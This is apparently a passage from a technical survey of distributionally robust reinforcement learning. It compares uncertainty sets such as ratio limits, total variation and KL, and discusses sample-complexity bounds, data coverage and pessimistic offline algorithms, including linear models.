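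HyTQ's proof relies on a general lemma that the excess loss of the dual step falls as $1/n$. The example with next states worth 0 or 1 contradicts the lemma, since the excess loss there can be of order $n^{-1/2}$. The proof takes a factor out of an average as if the remaining difference in losses could never be negative. For total variation, replacing the learned dual function with the constant $\alpha$ avoids the problem.

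Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, remove the need for an initial dataset. Their algorithm, RFL-φ, interacts only with the nominal environment. It handles limits rather than penalties, so it fits two dual functions, one for $\alpha$ and one for $b$. In each episode it keeps all Q-functions that fit the data about as well as the best one and follows the most optimistic of them.

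Its guarantee bounds the robust regret, the total gap between the best robust value and the robust values of the policies it used. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $B$ bounds the dual loss, and the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension $d$ measures how many different situations can reveal a new error in the Q-functions. It replaces the coverage condition, since the algorithm gathers its own data. The average regret per episode falls as $K^{-1/2}$.

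Two details of the results look wrong. The bound adds the dual approximation error only once, but a fixed error in every episode would normally add an amount proportional to $K$. The stated sample size for KL is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so it vanishes as the radius goes to zero, even though the ordinary learning problem still requires samples. For total variation, the sample size contains $\min(H, 1/\sigma)^2$, which fits the earlier observation that a constant risk of failure shortens the horizon.

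### What each set assumes about the new environment

A limit on the ratio suits environments where familiar events become more or less common. The divergences differ most from this limit in how they treat rare events. The next table gives the highest probability an adversary can assign to a single bad outcome.

| Nominal probability | Ratio limit, Λ = 2 | Total variation, 0.2 | Chi-square, 0.2 | KL, 0.2 |
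|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The four sets treat a common bad outcome similarly, but their limits for an outcome with probability 0.01 differ by a factor of ten. The total variation set is far too cautious if the concern is that a rare complication might become twice as common, but it is the only one of the four that protects against a new kind of failure.

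Only the total variation set can include next states that never occur in the data, and it needs the fail state to do so. The method can't estimate an unseen state's value from the data, so it assigns the lowest possible value. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar formally exclude such states, but their total variation formula lets the adversary reach the fail state from anywhere. The formula is exact only where failure already has positive probability, and it can be too cautious elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues also exclude unseen next states, because an online learner might need an exponential number of samples to prepare for states it almost never reaches.

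None of these sets accounts for how far apart two states are. When a heavier load makes a robot's arm stop a millimetre short every time, the ratio, KL and chi-square limits rule out the new position if the old dynamics were deterministic. Total variation counts the change as no smaller than a fall. Some integral probability metrics would count it as a small change, and Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed a robust actor-critic method, which learns a policy and its value function together, for sets based on integral probability metrics.

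## Does robustness need more data than ordinary offline learning?

Whether robustness needs more data than ordinary offline learning depends on the shape of the uncertainty set and on how well the data cover the states that matter in the worst case. A simulator helps separate these effects. It can produce transitions from any state-action pair, so it removes the coverage problem and leaves only the effect of the set's shape.

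### Sample sizes with a simulator

Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a learner draws the same number of transitions from every state-action pair. It estimates the nominal kernel from the observed frequencies and computes the best policy for that estimate. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of transitions that the hardest problems require is known up to constants and logarithms. Deng and colleagues give it as

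$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss in value. They then study step-by-step CVaR, which corresponds to the one-sided set with ratios between 0 and $1/\tau$. Their lower and upper bounds are

$$\frac{(1-\gamma\tau)\,SA}{\tau(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA}{\tau^2(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

For a fixed $\tau$ below 1 and a long horizon, the robust problem therefore needs more data than the ordinary one by a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives both bounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ as multiples of the ordinary rate, leaving out constants.

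| Level τ | Largest ratio | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 11 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 21 | 90 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 91 | 1,000 |

The lower bound comes from a problem with two important states. State 0 gives no reward, and state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In state 0, one action reaches state 1 with probability $p$ and the other with probability $p - \Delta$. The adversary removes the best $1-\tau$ fraction of outcomes, so the worst-case probability of reaching state 1 with the better action is $(p-(1-\tau))/\tau$. The better action is hardest to identify when this worst-case probability is about $1-\gamma$, so $p$ is just above $1-\tau$. A loss of $\epsilon$ then corresponds to a difference $\Delta$ of order $\tau(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon$, and detecting that difference takes about $p(1-p)/\Delta^2$ transitions. Since $p(1-p)$ is of order $\tau(1-\gamma\tau)$, this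 gives the lower bound above.

In the ordinary problem, $\tau = 1$ and $p$ is about $1-\gamma$. Almost every transition has the same outcome, so there is little noise and the learner saves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\tau = 1/3$, $p$ is about 2/3 and the noise stays large however long the horizon is. But when $\tau$ is at least $\gamma$, $1-\gamma\tau$ is less than $2(1-\gamma)$, so the noise is small again and the lower bound returns to the ordinary rate.

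The upper bound also improves to the ordinary rate when $\tau \ge \gamma$. The worst-case kernel is then within total variation distance $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ of the nominal one, and the next state's value has nearly the same variance under both, so the ordinary proof carries over. But the condition permits very little change. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case kernel can raise a transition probability by a factor of at most 1.11.

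The factor $SA$ in the lower bound depends on drawing the same number of transitions from every state-action pair. In the hard problem, only two actions in one state differ, so a learner that could choose where to sample might need far fewer transitions.

Deng and colleagues expected CVaR to increase the amount of data needed by only a factor of $1/\tau$, because the criterion uses only a fraction $\tau$ of the outcomes. They report that this holds for the CVaR of the total return. The extra horizon factor appears only when CVaR is applied at every step.

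### The two-sided set avoids the extra horizon factor

The two-sided ratio limit has $\tau = 1/(1+\Lambda)$, which never exceeds 1/2, so the condition $\tau \ge \gamma$ fails for any long horizon. But the lower limit on the ratio still helps. In the hard problem with $p = 2/3$, it prevents an adversary with $\Lambda = 2$ from pushing the probability of reaching state 1 below 1/3, so the adversary can't keep the process in state 0 for long.

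The same idea gives a general bound. For any admissible kernel $U$, the nominal probability of a next state is at most $\Lambda$ times its probability under $U$. Since the variance is the smallest mean squared distance from a constant,

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(V) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[(V-\mathbb{E}_U V)^2\right] \;\le\; \Lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_U(V).$$

The regression target changes by at most $\Lambda$ times any change in the next state's value, so its nominal variance is at most $\Lambda^3\,\mathrm{Var}_U(V)$. The ordinary proof works by adding up these variances along a trajectory, under the kernel for which $V$ is the value function. Taking $U$ to be the worst-case kernel suggests that evaluating a fixed policy to accuracy $\epsilon$ requires on the order of

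$$\frac{\Lambda^3\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

transitions when $\epsilon$ is small. At $\Lambda = 2$, this is eight times the ordinary rate at any horizon. The one-sided set with the same largest ratio needs between 11 and 40 times the ordinary rate at $\gamma = 0.9$, and between about 100 and 400 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. To extend the argument from evaluation to learning, a proof would also have to deal with a policy that depends on the data.

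The one-sided problem becomes easy again under extreme caution, when $\tau$ is no larger than the smallest positive transition probability, $p_{\min}$. The lower CVaR is then the lowest next-state value that can occur, so the learner only has to see every possible next state once. Deng and colleagues show that this takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ transitions, which are necessary and sufficient up to logarithms, regardless of the horizon or the accuracy. Under the two-sided set, such a small $\tau$ removes only the error in the CVaR, and the learner still has to estimate the ordinary mean, which has weight $1/\Lambda$.

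### Coverage when the data come from the policy under evaluation

Without a simulator, the data contain only the states that the recorded policy reached. Even when we evaluate that same policy, the worst-case kernel changes how often the policy visits each state.

Suppose a patient's condition worsens by one stage each day with probability 1/3, and otherwise the patient recovers completely. Of 59,049 patients, we would expect one to get worse ten days in a row. At $\Lambda = 2$ the worst-case kernel doubles the daily probability to 2/3, which raises the expected number to 1,024, or 1.7 per cent of patients. We would have to learn the value of the state they reach from the records of about one patient.

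This explains a large difference between published bounds. Deng and colleagues list a 2022 lower bound by Du and colleagues for step-by-step CVaR, which grows as $1/\tau^{H-1}$ for a problem of $H$ steps. At $\tau = 1/3$ and $H = 10$, this factor is 19,683. Deng and colleagues describe their own bounds, which are polynomial in the horizon, as tighter. But no algorithm can beat a valid lower bound in the same setting, so the two results must apply to different settings. Learners in Du and colleagues' work had to reach the bad states on their own, whereas a simulator lets the learner start in the tenth stage of the illness.

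A change of at most $\Lambda$ per step compounds to at most $\Lambda^t$ after $t$ steps. Suppose the data follow the policy's long-run distribution $\mu$ under the nominal kernel, and the policy also starts from $\mu$. If $d^-$ is the discounted distribution of visits under the worst-case kernel, then

$$\frac{d^-(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\Lambda)^t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\Lambda}.$$

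The sum is finite only if $\gamma\Lambda < 1$, so $\Lambda$ must be below 1.11 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and below about 1.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 1.8 for $\Lambda = 1.05$ and 10 for $\Lambda = 1.1$. For the one-sided set, the largest ratio is $1/\tau$, so the condition becomes $\tau > \gamma$. This is almost exactly the condition under which the simulator rate returned to the ordinary one.

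The largest ratio is a harsh measure, because it can come from a state that hardly affects the value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error bound needs only the mean square of the ratio. In one step, the mean square of the adversary's weight is at most $\kappa = \Lambda + 1/\Lambda - 1$, as the earlier argument about occupancy weighting showed. These factors multiply along a path. If the data follow the policy's discounted visits under the nominal kernel, from the same starting states, then

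$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(\frac{d^-(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\kappa} \qquad\text{if } \gamma\kappa < 1.$$

This allows a $\Lambda$ of up to 1.39 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\Lambda = 1.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the mean square is at most 2.7, so the factor $\sqrt{C}$ in the error bound becomes about 1.6.

For larger $\Lambda$ these formulas give no guarantee, but the actual ratio may still be small. In the two-state example from the section on confidence intervals, it never exceeded 1.8, even though $\Lambda$ was 2, because the next state did not depend on the current one and so the ratio could not compound over successive steps. Coverage becomes a serious problem when one unlikely transition leads to a state that makes the next one possible, as in a progressive illness.

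### Pessimism when the data cover only some behaviour

Most datasets cover only some of the policies that a learner might consider. Pessimistic algorithms deal with this by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value wherever data are scarce. They make the penalty large enough that, with high probability, the estimate $\hat J$ is at or below the true value $J$ of the policy they return. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest estimate, then

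$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\star) - \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\star) - \hat J(\pi^\star).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat J$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises it. The loss depends only on how far the best policy's estimated value is below its true value, so the data have to cover only what the best policy does.

Both inequalities also hold for robust values, but the remaining term is the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the best policy's value, which depends on the kernel that is worst for the current estimate. This kernel is not known in advance, so the guarantees require the data to cover the best robust policy under every kernel in the uncertainty set.

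Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, develop such a method for finite problems with a KL set of radius $\sigma$. Apart from small terms and a cap at the maximum return, their penalty is

$$\frac{c}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{\hat P_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of transitions recorded from the pair, and $\hat P_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive frequency among its next states. The product in the denominator is simply the number of times the rarest observed next state occurred. If a pair has 1,000 transitions and its rarest next state appeared four times, the penalty is as large as if there were only four relevant observations. A KL adversary can make a rare outcome many times more likely, so a small error in its estimated probability can have a large effect.

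The ratio limit would need a milder penalty. The regression target has a range of at most $\Lambda/(1-\gamma)$, so a standard concentration inequality gives a penalty of order

$$\frac{\Lambda}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{N(s,a)}},$$

which does not depend on the rarest next state.

Shi and Chi measure coverage by the largest ratio of the best robust policy's visits to the data, taken over all kernels in the set. They count at most $1/S$ of the visits to any pair, which prevents one very common pair from dominating the measure. With this clipped coefficient $C$ and $n$ independent transitions, the loss is at most of order

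$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{P_{\min}\,n}},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy meets under the nominal kernel. The dataset must also be large enough to contain the rare transitions at all.

Their lower bounds cover two ranges of the radius. When $\sigma$ is at most $(1-\gamma)/20$, every method needs at least about $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ transitions, as in ordinary offline learning. The second range lies slightly below $\log(1/P_{\min})$. This number is the divergence needed to make an outcome of probability $P_{\min}$ certain, so the adversary is close to being able to force the rarest outcome. The lower bound is then

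$$\frac{SC}{P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2\epsilon^2}.$$

The second bound can be larger or smaller than the ordinary rate, depending on $P_{\min}$. The theorem requires a horizon of at least about 6,000 steps. At that horizon, the bound is about 100 times the ordinary rate if $P_{\min}$ is $10^{-8}$, but only about a tenth of it if $P_{\min}$ is 1/6,000. The comparison is inconclusive when the bound is smaller, because a small lower bound doesn't prove that the problem is easy.

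As the radius $\sigma$ approaches zero, the upper bound grows without limit because of its factor $1/\sigma$, while the lower bound stays at the ordinary rate. The upper bound is probably too pessimistic for such small radii. Shi and Chi cite a 2023 method for learning with a simulator whose sample size does not depend on the radius once the radius is small enough, although it depends more heavily on $P_{\min}$.

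One test of the method used a gambler who tries to reach a balance of 50 within 100 coin flips. With 100 transitions for each combination of state, action and step, subtracting the penalty brought the learned policy closer to the best robust policy from every starting balance. This advantage shrank as the amount of data grew.

A separate test varied the coin's probability of heads, which was 60 per cent in the data. The robust policies were trained with radii of 0.01 and 0.2, which allow for probabilities as low as 53 and 29 per cent respectively. Policies trained with a larger radius won less often when the probability stayed close to 60 per cent, but did much better than the ordinary policy once it fell below about 50 per cent.

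### Double pessimism

The penalty shrinks as the data grow, while an uncertainty set for kernel shift keeps its width. A set built from confidence intervals serves the same purpose as the penalty and also shrinks, towards the nominal kernel, so with enough data it offers no protection against a change in the environment.

Suppose a bad outcome follows 10 per cent of recorded transitions, and the analyst fears it may become twice as common. The next table shows the upper end of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for the outcome's nominal probability, and double that value.

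| Recorded transitions | Allowing for sampling error | Also allowing for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.106 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.101 | 0.20 |

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this two-stage calculation into a general method. They fit a transition model by maximum likelihood and keep every model in the class that is close to it on the recorded state-action pairs. This is the confidence region. Each model in the region has its own uncertainty set, and the method computes

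$$\hat J(\pi) = \inf_{P\,\in\,\text{confidence region}}\;\; \inf_{U\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(P)} J_U(\pi),$$

where $J_U(\pi)$ is the value of the policy under kernel $U$. It returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

For a problem with $H$ steps and $n$ recorded trajectories, the loss is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_h}.$$

Here $C$ is the mean square of the ratio of visits to data, for the worst step and the worst kernel in the set. The term $\mathrm{Err}_h$ bounds the mean squared error that any model in the confidence region makes in the worst-case next-state value. With total variation sets, the bound becomes $\sqrt{C}\,H^2\sqrt{\log(\cdot)/n}$, where the logarithm measures the size of the model class. KL sets add a factor that grows exponentially with $H$. Blanchet and colleagues say that techniques from Shi and Chi would remove this factor in finite problems but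 would make the bound depend on the smallest probabilities.

They work out the bound only for these two divergences, but their framework also includes the ratio limit, and the closed form makes the missing step short. For any fixed threshold, the worst-case formula is the nominal mean of a function with a range of at most $\Lambda H$. If two kernels are at total variation distance $\delta$, the means of this function differ by at most $\Lambda H\delta$. The same limit applies after taking the maximum over thresholds, so $\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_h}$ is at most $\Lambda H$ times the root-mean-square distance between the kernels. The result is a loss of order

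$$\sqrt{C}\,\Lambda H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{n}}.$$

Quantile and CVaR sets are therefore compatible with pessimism and large state spaces, at least in principle. Because this method never fits a Q-function by regression, it needs a model class that contains the nominal kernel rather than robust completeness. That condition can be harder to meet, since a transition model has to describe the whole next state and not just its value.

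The compounding still affects the coverage coefficient $C$. Even if the data come from the best robust policy, $C$ can be as large as $\kappa^{H-1}$ under the ratio limit. For ten steps and $\Lambda = 2$, this is $1.5^9$, or about 38, which makes the loss bound about six times as large as with $C = 1$.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. The method has to find the policy that maximises a quantity containing two nested minimisations. In *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Xu object that this requires strong oracles (subroutines assumed to solve hard optimisation problems) and conclude that the method is not practical to implement.

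### Linear models

Liu and Xu obtain efficient algorithms by assuming more about the environment. In their model, the next-state distribution for every state-action pair is a mixture of the same $d$ unknown distributions, called factors. The mixture weights $\phi_1(s,a),\dots,\phi_d(s,a)$ are known, nonnegative and sum to 1. The adversary may change each factor by up to $\rho$ in total variation distance, and the change applies to every state-action pair that uses the factor. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) study nearly the same model in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*.

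This set links the adversary's choices at different state-action pairs, so it can be less conservative than a rectangular set. It also makes the robust Bellman operator linear in the weights, which guarantees robust completeness. In the earlier example with a kink, an action with setting $x$ led to a good state worth 10 with probability $x$ and otherwise to a bad state worth 0. These two states are the factors. With $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary replaces a fifth of the good factor with the bad state, and the robust value is $7.2x$, a straight line without the kink.

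A ratio limit on the factors would also remove the kink, but only by removing all robustness. Each factor has only one possible next state, so the adversary cannot change any probabilities.

Both papers subtract a penalty based on the matrix $M_h = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top$, which adds up the recorded weights at step $h$, with a small positive $\lambda$. Ordinary pessimistic algorithms for linear models use a penalty proportional to the first expression below, while the robust ones use the second:

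$$\sqrt{\phi^\top M_h^{-1}\phi} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j\sqrt{(M_h^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

The robust penalty is always at least as large. The algorithm has to find a separate worst case for every factor, so errors in different factors cannot cancel. If $K$ is the number of recorded trajectories, Liu and Xu's first algorithm has a loss of at most order

$$\sqrt{d}\,H\;\sup_{U\in\mathcal{U}}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star,U}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j(s_h,a_h)\sqrt{(M_h^{-1})_{jj}}\right].$$

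The corresponding ordinary bound has the first penalty inside the expectation and uses only the nominal kernel.

Suppose every recorded transition mixes two factors in equal parts, and so does the policy under evaluation. With $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 records, the ordinary expression is 0.01. The robust expression is about 0.71, and more records of this kind never bring it below that.

The larger penalty is necessary here. Suppose half the recorded next states are worth 10 and half are worth 0. Both factors could give 10 or 0 with equal probability, or one factor could always give 10 and the other always 0. The data would look the same, and the ordinary expectation is 5 in both cases. With $\rho = 0.2$, however, the worst-case expectation is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, because the adversary can shift a fifth of the probability from 10 to 0 in both factors in the first case but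 in only one factor in the second. Robust evaluation therefore needs data that distinguish the factors, even when the policy never uses them separately.

Wang and colleagues' bound implies that about $C d^2H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, where $C$ is a clipped coverage coefficient defined for each factor. They note that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ is comparable to that of a standard method for ordinary offline learning, so the need for additional data comes mainly from $C$. The double-pessimism method needs at least $d$ times as many trajectories according to its own bound. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, so that the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ has a smallest eigenvalue $\eta > 0$, the requirement is $dH^4/(\eta\epsilon^2)$. But $\eta$ is at most $1/d$, so this is no smaller than $d^2H^4/\epsilon^2$.

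The theorem also requires the number of trajectories to exceed a constant times $\log(KH/\delta)/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which the data visit a state-action pair at any step. This partly defeats the purpose of a linear model. If the data can visit a million pairs at one step, $d_{\min}$ is at most one in a million, and the theorem requires more than a million trajectories even if there are only ten factors.

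Robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. Liu and Xu's second algorithm gives more weight to transitions with less variable outcomes, and its loss is at most of order

$$\frac{dH\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

when the data explore the features well. The improvement over their first algorithm comes from a smaller range of values. If next-state values span a range $R$, their worst-case expectations span at most $(1-\rho)R$, because the adversary moves a fraction $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state. Adding a reward between 0 and 1 gives a range of at most $1 + (1-\rho)R$, so the range never exceeds $1/\rho$. With 100 steps and $\rho = 0.1$, values differ by at most 10 instead of 100, and the bound requires a hundredth as many trajectories as it would without this effect.

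Liu and Xu also prove a lower bound that matches the more detailed form of this guarantee up to a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. They still conclude that robust learning with linear functions is probably harder than ordinary learning, because the data must cover each factor separately and under every kernel in the set. The ratio limit does not reduce the data requirement comparably, because it leaves a deterministic kernel unchanged, and the range of values then stays as wide as in the ordinary problem.
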